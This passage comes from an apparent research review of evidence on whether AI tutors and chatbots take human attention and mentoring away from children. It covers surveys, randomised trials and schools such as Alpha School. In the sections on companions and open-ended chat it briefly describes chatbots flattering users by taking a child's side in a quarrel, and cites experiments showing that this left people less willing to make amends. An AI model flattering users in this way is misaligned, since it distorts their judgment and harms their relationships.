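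Most of the original gap is therefore associated with other differences between the students. The obvious explanation is that children turn to chatbots because they are lonely. But if chatbots also make children lonelier, adjusting for loneliness hides part of the harm, and 26 percent is too low. A survey taken at one time can't separate these possibilities. In NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026), the psychologist Anne Maheux, who worked on neither survey, says preliminary data suggest that the influence runs both ways.

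Secrecy could make things worse, because adults can't respond to distress they never hear about. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 young people turn to AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2 percent of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used chatbots for help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, and that 63 percent of them had told nobody. But 92 percent of the users found the advice at least somewhat helpful, and some might not have confided in anyone without a chatbot.

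### Four weeks of ChatGPT

Experiments can separate cause from effect better than surveys, but the longer ones have used adults. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people (average age 40) to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. ChatGPT is a general assistant, so the trial did not test tutors or purpose-built companions. Four of the paper's authors worked for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

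The researchers randomly assigned people to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked, which made nine groups. At the end, people who had spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, socialised less and were more emotionally dependent on it, even after the researchers accounted for their starting levels on each measure.

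Random assignment doesn't support that result, which is often the one people remember from the trial. Participants chose how long to chat, and someone having a bad month may both chat more and go out less. Across all the groups, people became very slightly less lonely and socialised very slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes.

The trial assigned topics at random, and the impersonal ones, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, were the closest to schoolwork. Heavy users given impersonal topics showed a smaller drop in socialising than those with a free choice, but more emotional dependence. So keeping a chatbot to school subjects might protect a child's social life without stopping her from becoming attached to the chatbot. This reading is tentative because it still depends on comparing people who chose to chat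 a lot with people who didn't.

Participants in the trial also chatted very little, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, or about two and a half hours over the four weeks. Maya's twenty minutes a day would add up to 60 hours over a 180-day school year, 24 times as much.

### Replacing friends or helping to make them

Researchers had a similar argument about the internet. According to the displacement hypothesis, time online replaces time with friends and family. According to the stimulation hypothesis, online contact strengthens friendships and leads to more time together.

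Early evidence supported the idea that internet use displaces relationships. In 1998 the psychologist Robert Kraut and colleagues reported on 169 people in Pittsburgh during their first year or two online. Those who used the internet more went on to talk less with their families and became somewhat lonelier and more depressed. But when the team followed up a few years later, most of the harm had disappeared. In 2007 Patti Valkenburg and Jochen Peter surveyed 1,210 Dutch children and teenagers and found that those who used instant messaging more also spent more time with their friends and felt closer to them. Messaging may not have caused this, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was replacing friends.

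Dutch teenagers mostly sent those messages to people they already knew. Messages to a chatbot don't reach a friend, so a chatbot could stimulate friendship only indirectly, for example by letting Maya rehearse an apology to Leila. Displacement is therefore a more natural guess for chatbots than it was for messaging.

A trial of an AI companion, however, gave little support to either hypothesis. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who chatted daily with the companion app Replika to people who played word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which gives results for the 183 participants after 21 days, reports that Replika had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. A month after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than Replika. The sample was too small to rule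 out a modest effect in either direction, and three weeks is short, but the result counts against the idea that companions quickly pull people away from their friends.

Some children may benefit from an easy partner. Çeri and Yılmaz worry about predictable machines in general, but accept that predictable robots have helped some autistic children engage with people. In 2018 Brian Scassellati and colleagues at Yale put a robot in the homes of 12 autistic children for a month. For half an hour a day it played social games with the child and a caregiver, and encouraged the two to look at each other. Afterwards the children were better at sharing attention with an adult when the robot wasn't there. The study had no control group, so practice with the tests or extra time with the caregiver might account for some of the gain. The caregiver also took part in every session, which is very different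 from leaving a child alone with a chatbot.

Shyness is more common than autism and more relevant to tutors. A boy who would never admit in front of his class that he doesn't understand negative numbers can ask an AI tutor about them ten times. Once he has caught up, he may feel able to raise his hand in class. But avoiding a fear tends to prolong it, which is why therapists treat anxiety by having people face what they fear in small steps. If the boy takes every question to the tutor, he may learn the mathematics and stay just as afraid of asking a person.

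*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, which surveyed students three times, finds signs of both effects. Feeling supported by chatbots predicted less loneliness later, but it also predicted more anxiety about social interaction, which in turn predicted more loneliness. The study was observational and short, so it doesn't firmly establish either effect. The shy boy's teacher could find out which effect is stronger for him by noticing whether he asks her more questions as the year goes on.

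### When a tutor becomes a companion

Findings on AI companions probably apply only weakly to a tutor used only for schoolwork. In the experiments on flattery, people were less willing to make amends after an AI took their side in a quarrel, which wouldn't happen with a tutor that discusses only algebra. In the Ontario survey, emotional support from AI was still linked to distress after the researchers controlled for schoolwork use, so homework help doesn't explain the link. A schoolwork tutor still answers instantly and needs nothing from the child, but none of these studies measured whether that alone makes children less patient with people.

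The findings would be more relevant if the tutor had a persona, meaning a name, a character and perhaps a voice that expresses feelings. *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (2026), a systematic review, found 20 studies in which children formed social ties with chatbots, ranging from deep attachments to working partnerships. Removing the persona might not prevent these ties. In 14 studies, the review identifies responsive, mentor-like guidance as something that leads children to treat a chatbot as a person, and a good tutor has to provide such guidance.

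A tutor that remembers Maya's trouble with brackets can choose better problems for her. But if it also remembers her quarrel with Leila and asks about it on Monday, it is doing what a friend does. Oh and colleagues describe a study of toys that simulated emotions, remembered what children had told them and adjusted their replies. Children saw these toys as social beings even when the toys responded unexpectedly. Because the toys combined several features, the study doesn't show how much memory contributed.

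Open-ended chat probably matters most, because it lets a child talk about the rest of her life. Say Maya tells the tutor that Dev did nothing for their group project and that she wants to leave his name off it. A tutor restricted to schoolwork could help her finish the project and suggest that she talk to Dev or the teacher. A flattering chatbot might tell her that she is being perfectly fair, which would leave her more certain that she is right and less willing to hear Dev's side.

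Children move easily from using AI for schoolwork to using it for emotional support. Arjun Sharda, a 15-year-old in Texas who uses chatbots to practise test questions, told NPR that he was so afraid of failing one of his first chemistry tests that he kept asking ChatGPT, "Will I be OK?" In the University of Ottawa survey of Ontario students, emotional use was more common among those who relied heavily on AI for schoolwork. Futurism reports a survey in which students whose schools used AI in more ways were more likely to know someone who considered an AI a friend or romantic partner. Knowing someone is a loose measure, and both surveys could reflect that some students and schools use AI more for everything. But many children do their homework with general chatbots that already combine open-ended chat with memory and a friendly manner. The research on AI companions is relevant to those children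 now, even if they only wanted help with schoolwork.

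## Do AI tutors take human attention away from children or free more of it?

Even an AI tutor that never flatters Maya could harm her if it left her with less attention from her father or her teacher. This displacement claim is in principle the easiest of the three to check, because researchers could count the minutes of attention children get, but hardly any have. Most of the evidence is self-reports from students and teachers.

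An AI tutor could reduce or worsen human contact in three ways. A child may stop asking people for help because the tutor is quicker. A school may employ fewer adults, or give the same adults more children, because software does part of the teaching. And teachers and students may come to distrust each other over AI use, which worsens the time they still spend together. Khan hopes instead that teachers will have more time to mentor if a machine does the explaining. All of these effects could occur in the same school, and what matters for a child is their combined effect.

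### Feeling less connected to a teacher

The most quoted figure comes from *Hand in Hand* (Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee, 2025), a report by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit that campaigns on digital rights. In its national survey of 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12, roughly ages 14 to 18, half agreed that using AI in class makes them feel less close to their teacher.

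AI use in class covers much more than AI tutors, since teachers in the same survey also used AI to write lesson materials and to grade. A student who gets a program's comments on an essay might well feel more distant from the teacher, even without ever having used an AI tutor. Forty-nine percent of students agreed that a teacher who uses AI in class is not really doing the job.

The breakdown by AI use is more informative than the headline figure. Among students who reported four to six uses of AI in their classes, 56 percent felt less connected, compared with 46 percent of those who reported one use or none. The second group had little or no AI in class to distance them, so many of them were probably giving an opinion about AI in classrooms in general. People also tend to agree with survey statements, so a neutral question might have lowered all the figures.

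The ten-point gap between the two groups is better evidence of an effect than the 50 percent figure. But with about 340 students in each group, the true gap could be from about 2 to 18 points, and schools that use a lot of AI may differ in other ways, such as having larger classes. The survey gives some reason to think that AI in class makes a minority of students feel more distant from their teachers, but it doesn't show that these students spend less time with their teachers.

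### Questions that no longer reach people

When Maya asks her teacher why the 4 has to be multiplied too, the teacher learns that Maya skips brackets and that she is willing to ask. If Maya asks her father at the kitchen table, he may end up hearing about the quarrel with Leila. If she asks an AI tutor, she gets her answer, but neither adult learns any of this.

How often this happens depends on how researchers ask. In the survey by Laird and colleagues, 38 percent of students said they would rather work with AI than with a teacher when they don't understand something. Among students whose schools used AI for many purposes, 52 percent said so.

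Teenagers, however, say they turn first to people more often than to AI when stuck on schoolwork. Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) covers 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17, interviewed in April and May 2026. Asked what they usually do first, 26 percent said they ask a teacher or parent and 14 percent a friend, for a total of 40 percent. Another 10 percent go to an AI tool and 12 percent run an internet search that comes with an AI summary, for a total of 22 percent. A quarter try to work it out alone.

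These answers are compatible, since a teenager may prefer the chatbot and still ask his mother because she is sitting next to him. But the second survey makes it hard to believe that most American teenagers have stopped asking people. It can't show whether fewer ask than before, because nobody asked teenagers the same question in, say, 2021, and it doesn't cover what they do second. Purpose-built tutors such as Khanmigo, which many students with access barely open, account for little of this use. Among teenagers who used AI for schoolwork, 14 percent used one, compared with 68 percent who used general chatbots.

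Researchers at Harvard's Center for Digital Thriving are more worried. In *An AI Policy Isn't a Playbook*, Tench, Weinstein and colleagues (2026) argue that teachers are coming to know less about their students, because the signals they rely on, such as how a student writes and what she asks, disappear when the student uses AI. The report draws on a national survey of more than 1,000 public school teachers and principals, and on interviews with 12 educators and 31 people aged 15 to 19. One 16-year-old said, "I don't usually go to my teachers. I kind of just go to Chat." Tench, who led the research, says in ABC News' *New report looks at how AI is impacting trust* (2026) that teachers "don't get the questions that their students would normally ask them".

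Interviews like these show that some students have stopped going to their teachers, and they help explain why that matters, but they can't show how common it is.

The most detailed account of this change concerns older students and their classmates. For *All Roads Lead to ChatGPT* (2025), Hou, Man and colleagues interviewed 17 computing undergraduates at seven North American universities between June and October 2024. Thirteen said that requests for help from other students now often pass through AI. One woman who never used AI said that when she asked friends for a hint, they sent her code from ChatGPT. Another student said she pasted classmates' questions into ChatGPT, sent them the answer, and felt she had done nothing when they thanked her.

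Eleven of the 17 had noticed effects on their community, such as more isolation. One said that her courses still had group chats on Discord, a messaging platform, but hardly anyone posted in them because ChatGPT answered most questions. A fourth-year student who sat on the board of an honours society saw less contact between beginners and experienced students, which means less mentoring. Another liked that "with ChatGPT, you don't have to be polite." Asking a person for help is ordinary social practice, since it involves reading her tone and judging whether she is in a hurry.

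Some students also described benefits, saying they spent less time stuck and more time programming, which they enjoyed. Hou and colleagues call the reported changes anecdotal. The students had volunteered through advertisements, and the interviewers asked them how AI had affected their contact with peers, which encourages people to notice a change.

These undergraduates' circumstances are very different from Maya's. They choose whether to leave their rooms, and one admitted that relying on ChatGPT might keep him in his. An eleven-year-old like Maya spends the school day with classmates and teachers whether she has a question or not. ChatGPT was also unusually good at programming in 2024, so computing students had more reason than most to stop asking friends. Younger students now have tools that are as good at their own subjects, so the pattern could spread to them, but this study can't show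 that it has.

All of this research also faces the problem that a question put to an AI tutor isn't always one the child would otherwise have asked a person. Hou and colleagues, citing earlier work, note that students often keep quiet because they fear looking stupid or being a burden. Suppose Maya asks an AI tutor ten questions in a week, seven of which she would otherwise have kept to herself. The tutor's records would show ten questions, but her father and teacher would have lost only three. To measure the loss, researchers would have to count the questions children ask people before and after they get an AI tutor, and compare the change with that among children who didn't get one.

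### When teachers and students suspect each other

Suppose Dev hands in a history essay that is much better than his last. If his teacher believes he wrote it, she will be pleased and may tell his parents that he has a talent for history, as Mrs. Sehgal did for Mishra. If she suspects he used a chatbot, she will ask him to account for the essay, and he can't prove that the work is his. She then loses the chance to notice something good about him, and he learns that she doesn't believe him, even though they may spend as much time together as before.

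Tench and colleagues call this "two-way suspicion", because students suspect teachers of using AI too. Among survey respondents who had faced a dilemma over AI, 74 percent of teachers and 69 percent of principals described one that involved cheating. These percentages cover only people who had faced a dilemma, so they don't show that three-quarters of all teachers suspect their students. In the interviews, some students said they deliberately did worse work to avoid being accused.

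University teachers describe something similar. Gu, Santo and colleagues (2026), in *To Police or to Guide*, interviewed 13 computing instructors at nine American institutions. Many had responded to AI by making their assessments harder to cheat on, for example by returning to paper exams. They reported that policing AI use had become an extra burden and that relations with students had got worse. The study covers only the instructors' side, and university instructors usually know their students much less well than primary school teachers do.

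General chatbots cause most of this suspicion because they will write a student's essay. A tutor that won't write the essay and lets the teacher see the conversation could reduce suspicion, since Dev could show how he turned a poor first draft into a good essay. The suspicion is therefore better evidence about AI in schools as a whole than about AI tutors.

Banning AI may not restore trust. In the Common Sense Media survey, 44 percent of the teenagers who used AI for schoolwork had come across a tool their school had blocked, and 59 percent of those, or about a quarter of the users, had used their own device to get around the block. Yet only 44 percent of all the teenagers surveyed said a teacher had ever discussed when they should and should not use AI. Tench and colleagues recommend such conversations. Lydia Bach, a student in her final year of school, told ABC News that she has much more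 faith in teachers who will discuss AI openly. If she is typical, schools could restore some of the lost trust with little effort.

### Twenty-five pupils or fifty

An AI tutor can do some of a teacher's work. Schools can then keep their teachers and give children more human attention, as Khan hopes, or cut staff, as others fear.

Suppose a teacher spends a 50-minute lesson teaching 25 pupils and divides her time equally, so each gets 2 minutes. If an AI tutor takes over half the teaching, each pupil needs only 1 minute from her. If the class stays at 25, teaching takes 25 minutes and she has another 25 for anything else, such as asking a quiet boy how he is getting on. If the school raises the class to 50 and saves a salary, teaching takes the whole lesson.

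| Pupils in the class | Teacher's time per pupil | Spent on teaching | Left for mentoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25, no AI tutor | 2 min | 2 min | none |
| 25, with AI tutor | 2 min | 1 min | 1 min |
| 30, with AI tutor | 1 min 40 s | 1 min | 40 s |
| 40, with AI tutor | 1 min 15 s | 1 min | 15 s |
| 50, with AI tutor | 1 min | 1 min | none |

The software is the same in the last four rows. It displaces half of each child's time with the teacher in a class of 50 but none in a class of 25. Test results might not differ, since every child gets the same amount of teaching.

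The middle rows are harder to judge. In a class of 30, each pupil loses 20 seconds of the teacher's time but gains 40 seconds of mentoring. The value of that exchange depends on whether teachers influence children more by encouraging them or by helping them with hard sums, and Jackson's data can't show which.

All these amounts are small. One minute a lesson comes to 3 hours over a 180-day school year, or 15 hours if it happens in five subjects. By the two earlier estimates from mentoring trials, 15 hours with an adult has an effect of 0.01 to 0.07 SD. A change that small would not be noticeable in any one child, though it would affect many children. No teacher divides her time equally, so a few children who need her could gain or lose much more.

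There is little evidence on what happens to children when AI tutors replace some of their teachers' attention. In the 1980s, researchers in Tennessee randomly assigned young children to classes of 13 to 17 or 22 to 25 students. Those in the smaller classes scored about 0.2 standard deviations higher on tests, so the number of children per teacher can matter, at least for learning at that age. But nobody has randomly assigned children to classes of 50 with an AI tutor or classes of 25 without one.

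Some schools have no permanent maths teacher for an AI tutor to displace. If a school has advertised for one all year without success, and its pupils have had a string of supply teachers who don't know their names, an AI tutor takes little human attention away from them. The danger is that the school may eventually stop advertising once lessons run tolerably well without a maths teacher.

### What teachers do with the time they save

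Khan's hope will come true only if AI saves teachers time and they spend that time on children. There is decent evidence for the first condition.

The best evidence that AI saves teachers time comes from a trial in England, published in 2024 by the Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that funds research in schools. It involved 259 science teachers in 68 secondary schools. Those given ChatGPT and a guide to using it spent about 56 minutes a week planning lessons for two year groups, compared with 82 minutes for the other teachers. In a 2025 Gallup survey, American teachers who used AI at least weekly reported a much larger saving of 5.9 hours a week. The two results are hard to compare because the survey covered all of a teacher's work, not just lesson planning, and the 5.9 hours is the teachers' own estimate.

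A secondary school teacher may see 125 pupils, so a saving of 25 minutes a week would give each one only 12 more seconds of attention a week. Teachers also tend to plan in the evening, so the time they save usually isn't time they could spend with pupils. A teacher who goes to bed earlier may be more patient with pupils the next day, but no one has measured this benefit.

More than half of the 806 teachers Laird and colleagues surveyed agreed that AI gives teachers more time to interact directly with their students, and those who used AI in more ways were more likely to see such benefits. But half of students that same year felt less connected. Both groups could be right if the extra time goes to only a few students or is shorter than teachers think. Teachers who like AI may also see benefits that aren't there.

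A randomised trial in Turkey casts some doubt on the hope that AI will free more human attention for children. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania followed 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students in a chain of private schools for ten weeks in spring 2025 (Barshay, 2026, *Teachers save time with AI. Their students may pay the price*). They randomly chose which teachers would get an assistant built on ChatGPT and tailored to the national curriculum. The teachers mostly used it to write lecture notes, assignments and exams. Sungu, Lira and Duckworth report in *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* that interest in and enjoyment of lessons fell by 0.11 SD among students whose teachers had the assistant. Exam results didn't change on average, but they fell among students whose teachers had been getting weaker results before the trial.

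If the teachers had spent a lot of the saved time on their students, the students would probably have enjoyed lessons more. But the researchers didn't observe any classrooms, so nobody knows how much time the teachers saved or how they used it. The teachers may have given students more attention but also duller worksheets, and the worksheets may have had the larger effect. Alp Sungu, who led the study, suspects that teachers lost their personal voice when they used material written by AI. Teachers in the control group could use other AI tools, which probably made the difference between the groups smaller. The AI assisted teachers, who still taught the lessons themselves, so the study tests Khan's suggestion about lesson planning but provides little evidence about having AI explain the material to students.

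The closest look at this inside a classroom is more than thirty years old. Janet Schofield, a social psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, and her colleagues observed high-school geometry classes that used an early AI tutor. In 1994 they reported that students thought their teacher gave better help than the tutor but still preferred having the tutor. While the class worked at computers, the teacher stopped lecturing and went from student to student, giving more of her time to those who were struggling. This is what Khan hopes for. But the school used the tutor in addition to the teacher, and the tutor couldn't hold a conversation, so it couldn't replace the friendlier part of her job.

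Teachers may also need help to spend the time well, because they can't easily tell which of 25 children working at screens need them. In 2018 Kenneth Holstein and colleagues gave teachers glasses that showed, above each child's head, whether that child was stuck or misusing an AI maths tutor. Teachers with the glasses spent more time with the children who knew least at the start, and those children learned more.

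### Alpha School and its guides

Alpha School, a chain of private schools that began in Austin, Texas, has gone further than almost anyone in separating teaching from mentoring. Its pupils spend about two hours each morning studying academic subjects with software that chooses each child's next exercise based on earlier answers. In the afternoon they do projects and workshops on subjects such as public speaking and running a business. The adults, whom the school calls "guides", don't give academic lessons. They set goals with the children, encourage them when they flag, and run the workshops.

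On paper, then, Alpha has done what Khan proposes, and its children may get more mentoring than most pupils do. A parent who wrote a long and mostly favourable account for the blog Astral Codex Ten in 2025 thought the guides were essential, and that the school had more and better adults per child than an ordinary one. The same parent found that academic work took up most of the morning, and that the software contained no generative AI and was closer to an elaborate checklist that brought back old material at intervals. If so, Alpha is evidence about schools that teach by software, and only indirectly about conversational AI tutors.

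The families aren't typical either. Fees in 2025 were about $40,000 a year in Austin and up to $75,000 in San Francisco, but around $10,000 at a campus in Brownsville, Texas. Parents who pay such fees for an unusual school tend to have money and time for their children. A child who hated the software would probably leave, and *Wired* reported in October 2025 that some families had withdrawn from the Brownsville campus over pressure to meet the software's targets.

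Alpha says that its pupils score in the top 1 or 2 percent nationally and learn at twice the normal speed. By late 2025, no outside researchers had published an evaluation. Alpha's figures also cover only test scores, whereas the case for guides is about character and relationships. In January 2025, Pennsylvania's education department rejected an application from Unbound Academy, a related school, to open as a publicly funded charter school, and called the AI teaching model untested. Arizona had approved a similar application a month earlier. If publicly funded schools of this kind had more applicants than places, they would admit children by lottery, and researchers could properly test the model by comparing the friendships and conduct of children who won and lost.

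Alpha does show that a school can hand instruction to software and keep its adults, though newspapers have reported that it pays its guides salaries of more than $100,000. David Game College, a private college in London, made a similar choice in 2024, when it put about 20 teenagers in a class taught by AI with three adult "learning coaches", for fees of about £27,000 a year. Both schools sell adult attention to parents who can afford it, which gives them a strong incentive to keep classes small, but a school district with a budget deficit has a reason to move down the table towards 50.

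### The Brookings report

The broadest recent assessment of the risks and benefits is the Brookings Institution's *A new direction for students in an AI world*, published in January 2026. Its researchers call the project a "premortem", an exercise in which people imagine that a plan has failed and work out why. They consulted more than 500 students, parents, teachers, education leaders and technologists in 50 countries, reviewed over 400 studies, and questioned a panel of experts. They concluded that the risks of generative AI in children's education currently "overshadow its benefits".

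They reach this conclusion because they think the risks differ in kind from the benefits, not because they found more harms than benefits. The risks include damage to a child's ability to learn, her well-being, and her trust in teachers and classmates. Without these, a benefit such as quicker feedback on an essay is of little use to her. They also think the outcome depends on how schools and companies act, and that there is still time to change it.

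The argument is reasonable, but it depends on how likely the damage is, and the report is weaker on that point. William Penuel, an education professor at the University of Colorado Boulder, objects in *NEPC Review* (2026) that it doesn't systematically weigh evidence. According to the National Education Policy Center's *Cautionary Brookings Report Attempts to Weigh Opportunities and Risks of Generative AI* (2026), he finds the report useful for anticipating harms and benefits, but thinks readers could draw quite different conclusions from it because it doesn't sort evidence by quality or type.

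His objection matters a good deal for displacement. A trial with 193 teachers and a worried remark in a focus group can both support the claim that AI harms motivation, but not equally well. Much of the research can't establish causes. *Artificial intelligence in K–12 schools* cites a review that found more than 800 relevant papers, of which only 20 were high-quality causal studies of effects on students or educators. A premortem also asks people what could go wrong, so it will collect more risks than benefits. That makes it useful for listing dangers but poorly suited to deciding whether they outweigh the benefits.

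Piedmont Exedra's *4 takeaways from new report on AI's risks in education* reports that nearly one in five teachers worried about AI's influence on students' well-being, while only 7 percent of students mentioned emotional harm from chatbots. The researchers say that the students may be unharmed, or may be unable to recognise that they depend on a chatbot. Both explanations are reasonable, so the students' answers are weak evidence either way.

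Brookings also found that trust between students and teachers was eroding on both sides, much as Tench and colleagues did at Harvard. Both teams relied heavily on asking people who were already hearing a great deal about AI and cheating, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. More interviews would probably produce the same finding. Counting whom children talk to over a few weeks, in schools with and without an AI tutor, would add more evidence.

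## What have trials of AI tutors found, and what did they leave unmeasured?

Most randomised trials of AI tutors have measured test scores, not whether children talk to people less. Researchers could easily measure this too, because they already have similar groups of pupils with and without a tutor. The trials still help to assess the worry that AI tutors displace human mentors, since they show how much children use the tutors and what adults do while children use them.

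### With a teacher in the room

*Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM team and Fab AI, reports the largest gain in the recent school trials. The trial covered 1,763 pupils aged 13 or over in 48 maths classes at 12 schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose about half the classes to use Gemini, Google's chatbot, in half of their maths lessons for eight weeks. These classes used the Guided Learning setting, in which Gemini mostly asks questions and seldom gives answers. The other classes had their usual lessons.

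The teacher introduced the topic, and pupils then used Gemini on a shared device, always in pairs, with one typing while the other took notes and helped to think. Afterwards the class discussed what it had learned. Pupils in these classes scored 0.26 SD higher in maths than pupils without Gemini, enough to move an average child from the 50th to about the 60th percentile. The confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true effect could be very small or very large. The whole gain came from grade 8, while grade 7 pupils with Gemini did slightly worse than those without it. The Gemini classes also had devices, pair work and a set lesson plan, so the AI may not explain all of the gain.

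These lessons may even have increased pupils' contact with their teachers. In focus groups, teachers described walking from table to table instead of lecturing. One recalled pupils calling "Mister, please come and help me here" from all sides, partly because many had trouble reading what Gemini wrote. Teachers also put stronger pupils with weaker ones so they could help each other. But the researchers held focus groups only with teachers, so pupils' own accounts are missing.

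*One Click Away* describes a trial of Khanmigo in Tennessee in which an adult was also in the room. Pupils who were behind in maths attended daily sessions in groups of about four to eight. Pupils in randomly chosen grades practised on Khan Academy with Khanmigo available, while those in the other grades continued their usual mix of teacher-led practice and software without a chatbot. Over a school year, the pupils with Khanmigo gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD more in maths than the others.

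Khan Academy's exercises seem to produce about the same gain without Khanmigo, so the AI may have contributed little. Nearly every pupil tried it, but the median pupil wrote to it in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions in which they made mistakes. About one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. The others included "idk", bare numbers and requests for jokes.

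Both groups attended 94 percent of their sessions, so they spent the same amount of time in a room with an adult. The trial didn't record how much the adult talked with them. In four of the 18 schools, the comparison groups used only software, so there was little conversation for Khanmigo to displace. In another four, the comparison groups used no software, so pupils with Khanmigo may have got less explanation from the teacher.

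### With a human tutor behind the screen

In other trials, a human tutor and an AI worked together. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by the LearnLM team and the maths platform Eedi, reports a seven-week trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools. When pupils in the comparison group got a question wrong, they saw a pre-written hint. The other pupils instead started a text chat with a tutor. For each chat, the human tutor was randomly assigned either to write the messages or to check messages drafted by LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching. Pupils saw the same screen either way.

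Pupils got the first question on the next topic right 56 percent of the time after a hint, 61 percent after a chat with a human tutor, and 66 percent after a chat with LearnLM. The gap between human and LearnLM chats could be due to chance, but LearnLM probably did at least as well. Human tutors checked every LearnLM message and changed about a quarter of them, so the trial doesn't support the suggestion in SCALE Initiative's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* that AI can be a reliable teaching tool "on its own".

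Tutors made 44 percent of their changes to adjust the pace, often because LearnLM kept asking questions after a pupil had lost patience. They made another 20 percent to adjust the tone or make a message more personal. One tutor liked to greet pupils she had helped before with something like "Oh Sarah, it's you again", which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no record of earlier chats. Eedi could easily give LearnLM that record, but a pupil might care less about a greeting from a machine.

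The same pupils had both kinds of chat, so the trial couldn't have shown whether either kind affected their confidence or relationships over time. A larger follow-up trial avoids this problem by keeping each pupil in one group throughout, according to its registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026). Eedi's *Launched* describes a 12-week trial with 1,525 pupils in ten schools, comparing pre-written material, human tutors, and two versions of a supervised AI tutor, one of which also receives information about the pupil's earlier work. The researchers planned to ask pupils about their motivation, their belief in their own ability and their attitude to mistakes, but the registration lists no questions about teachers or classmates. Eedi expected results in summer 2026 and doesn't appear to have published them by early December.

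Tutor CoPilot suggests replies to a human tutor, who decides what to write to the child. Rose Wang and colleagues at Stanford tested it in 2024 with about 900 online tutors and 1,800 American schoolchildren. The comparison group had human tutors who worked without the suggestions. Pupils whose tutors had Tutor CoPilot were four percentage points more likely to master a topic, and, according to *One Click Away*, the pupils of the least experienced tutors gained most. Every child in the trial had a human tutor, so the AI did not displace any tutors.

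### Left to use the tutor alone

Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, tested what a person adds when an AI does the teaching. They ran two American trials of an AI reading tutor, in which more than 80 percent of the children were economically disadvantaged. One trial had 174 children in grades 1 to 5 at five after-school sites. The other had 181 children in grades 1 to 3, who used the tutor during the school day at two primary schools.

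All the children were supposed to have at least two half-hour sessions a week, for 14 to 31 weeks depending on the site. Children in the comparison group were meant to work alone with the AI for the whole session. The other children met a human tutor in groups of two to five. They began with a ten-minute check-in, used the AI for 15 minutes and ended with a few minutes of reflection. The tutors didn't teach reading. They encouraged the children, kept order and dealt with technical problems. At the after-school sites the tutors were staff, and in the two schools they were middle-school pupils who were good at English.

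Of the children left to work alone, 39 percent at the after-school sites and 47 percent in the schools never used the AI tutor. Including these children, average use was 2.2 minutes a week at the after-school sites and 5.2 minutes in the schools. The company that provides the tutor says children typically start to benefit at about 30 minutes a week.

Children with a human tutor used the AI more, although their sessions left only half as much time for it. In the schools, they used it for an extra 4.4 minutes a week and read 80 percent more stories. At the after-school sites, they used it for an extra minute a week, which could be due to chance, and read 71 percent more stories. Having a human tutor didn't make children more likely to try the AI, and in neither setting did they read better at the end of the year than children without one. That isn't surprising, since the extra use over the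 whole trial added up to about 98 minutes in the schools and 22 minutes after school.

The most likely explanation is that young children work harder when someone is paying attention. A seven-year-old can ignore an AI tutor without disappointing anyone, but she may not want to disappoint the twelve-year-old sitting next to her. If so, the trials provide some experimental evidence that accountability matters, at least for getting started on schoolwork.

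Human tutors may also have increased use in practical ways, such as by fixing a forgotten password, whether or not the child cared what the tutor thought. The effects varied widely between sites. At one after-school site, children with a human tutor used the AI 5.5 minutes a week more than the comparison group, while at another they used it 1.4 minutes less. On average, children in the comparison groups used the AI in only about four weeks of the trial. They may have missed some of the other weeks because adults cancelled or didn't supervise sessions, rather than because they lacked motivation.

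Robinson and colleagues measured minutes, stories and reading scores, but didn't report whether the younger children grew fond of their tutors or whether the older pupils became more considerate through helping them. That is a pity, because the school programme gave children of different ages a reason to sit down together twice a week. If an AI handled the reading instruction, many more older pupils could be mentors, since they wouldn't need to know how to teach.

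A tutor that children use this little can't displace much time with mentors. In the schools, children used it for 5.2 minutes a week over about 22 weeks, or just under two hours in total. Even if they would otherwise have spent all of that time with an attentive adult, and the AI provided none of the same benefit, the earlier estimates from mentoring trials imply a loss of less than 0.01 SD in social or moral development, which is too small to detect.

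Use may rise. In January 2026 Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically when a pupil starts an exercise, but *One Click Away* reports no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it. Khan Academy has since redesigned the tutor to take a more active part in practice. These figures also come from tutors that schools provided, so we can infer little from them about a fourteen-year-old who chooses to do all her homework with ChatGPT.

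### Trials with university students

The most discouraging result comes from a study of adults. Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, reports that an AI assistant undermined college students' engagement and hurt their grades. She contrasts this with a middle-school study by the same researcher, which found tentative evidence that a little maths practice with an AI might help struggling pupils. The college students' lower engagement could mean that they spent less time with teachers and classmates, or only that they made less effort.

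Other trials with adults had better results. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) found a benefit when instructors designed the AI. In *StudentBench* (2026), AI tutors and human tutors on live video calls produced equal gains on the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate school.

The way students use AI may explain some of the difference. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students allowed to use AI scored 0.28 SD higher on a test immediately afterwards, and 0.21 SD higher a week later without AI. The gains lasted among students who mostly asked for explanations and faded among those who had the AI write for them.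 But students chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener to begin with.

None of this shows how an AI tutor affects a child's social life, because university students have already done much of their growing up and decide for themselves whether to go to class. The trials do show that two AI tutors can have opposite effects, so a good result for one product is weak evidence about another.

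### What the researchers measured

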